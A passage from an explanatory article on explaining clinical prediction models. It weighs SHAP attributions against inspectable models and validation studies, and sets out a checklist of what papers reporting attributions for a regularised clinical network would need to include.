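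Others prefer models that people can inspect directly. The spinal model would suit this approach, since it has only 12 features and three possible diagnoses. Its published results table lists performance measures but not coefficients. With the coefficients, the constants and the scaling of each feature, readers could calculate every prediction themselves, and the SHAP chart would add little. Simple models are sometimes less accurate. In the carotid study, logistic regression did far worse than the final model, but in the GRASP experiments it scored slightly higher than XGBoost on a measure that balances both kinds of error (0.436 versus 0.416 in the US data), though this comparison depends on the cutoff for predicting death.

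Carriero and colleagues doubt that a clear line separates simple models from complex ones. A regression with hundreds of features can be much harder to follow than a small network. A readable coefficient is also no better than a SHAP value at revealing a cause.

A third position is that hospitals can use unexplained models that have been properly tested. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and impact studies, which measure how a model affects decisions. It warns that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation confirms what they believe, or dismiss a good model because its explanation doesn't. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European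 Society for Organ Transplantation, likewise bases trust on performance, including results for each relevant group of patients, but says SHAP still has some use.

The usual reply concerns trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that patients may be unwilling to seek care or share information if nobody can say how a system reaches its decisions. It also quotes the answer that doctors mainly need to know that a system is accurate and reliable. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this answer, because explanations made participants more confident without detectably improving their decisions.

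The case for validation and impact studies is stronger when the question is whether to use a model, because an attribution can be faithful to a model that harms patients. But validation can miss a fault that every test hospital shares. The lactate model would pass validation in a second hospital whose doctors order the test in the same way, and fail when ordering habits change. An attribution could reveal that risk beforehand, provided someone then tests the suspected dependence directly.

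### What a paper would have to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as how the method represents an absent feature and what it compares the patient with. For a regularised clinical network, readers would need at least the following:

| Information | What readers could check |
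|---|---|
| The exact model explained, and whether it is the one in use | Whether the attributions come from an earlier model, such as one fitted before feature selection |
| The output scale, the base value and every SHAP value for one patient | Whether the values add up to the prediction |
| The SHAP version, software settings and background sample | How the software filled in absent features, and with whose values |
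| The penalty, its strength, any cutoff for small weights and any refitting | Which features the final network really excludes |
| The patients used to select features, choose the penalty and compute SHAP values | Whether the test patients influenced the model |
| The share of missing values in each column, and how the developers filled them in | Whether a score may reflect the ordering of a test |
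| Rankings from networks retrained with other seeds and resamples | Which parts of the ranking are stable |
| Results of replacing single values and of shuffling columns in new patients | Whether the network depends on a feature, and whether its accuracy relies on it |

The last row matters most for a claim about what the model "uses", because the other rows describe how the developers produced the attributions but don't test them. A claim about the disease or a treatment would need evidence from outside the model, such as a trial.

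Readers can run further tests if the developers publish the fitted network with its preprocessing steps and some rows of artificial patient data. Developers can often do this even when privacy rules prevent them from sharing the real records. They also need to keep their own files. Xiang and colleagues identified the flaw in their feature selection but couldn't repeat the analysis without that flaw, because the original recordings and intermediate feature files were no longer available.
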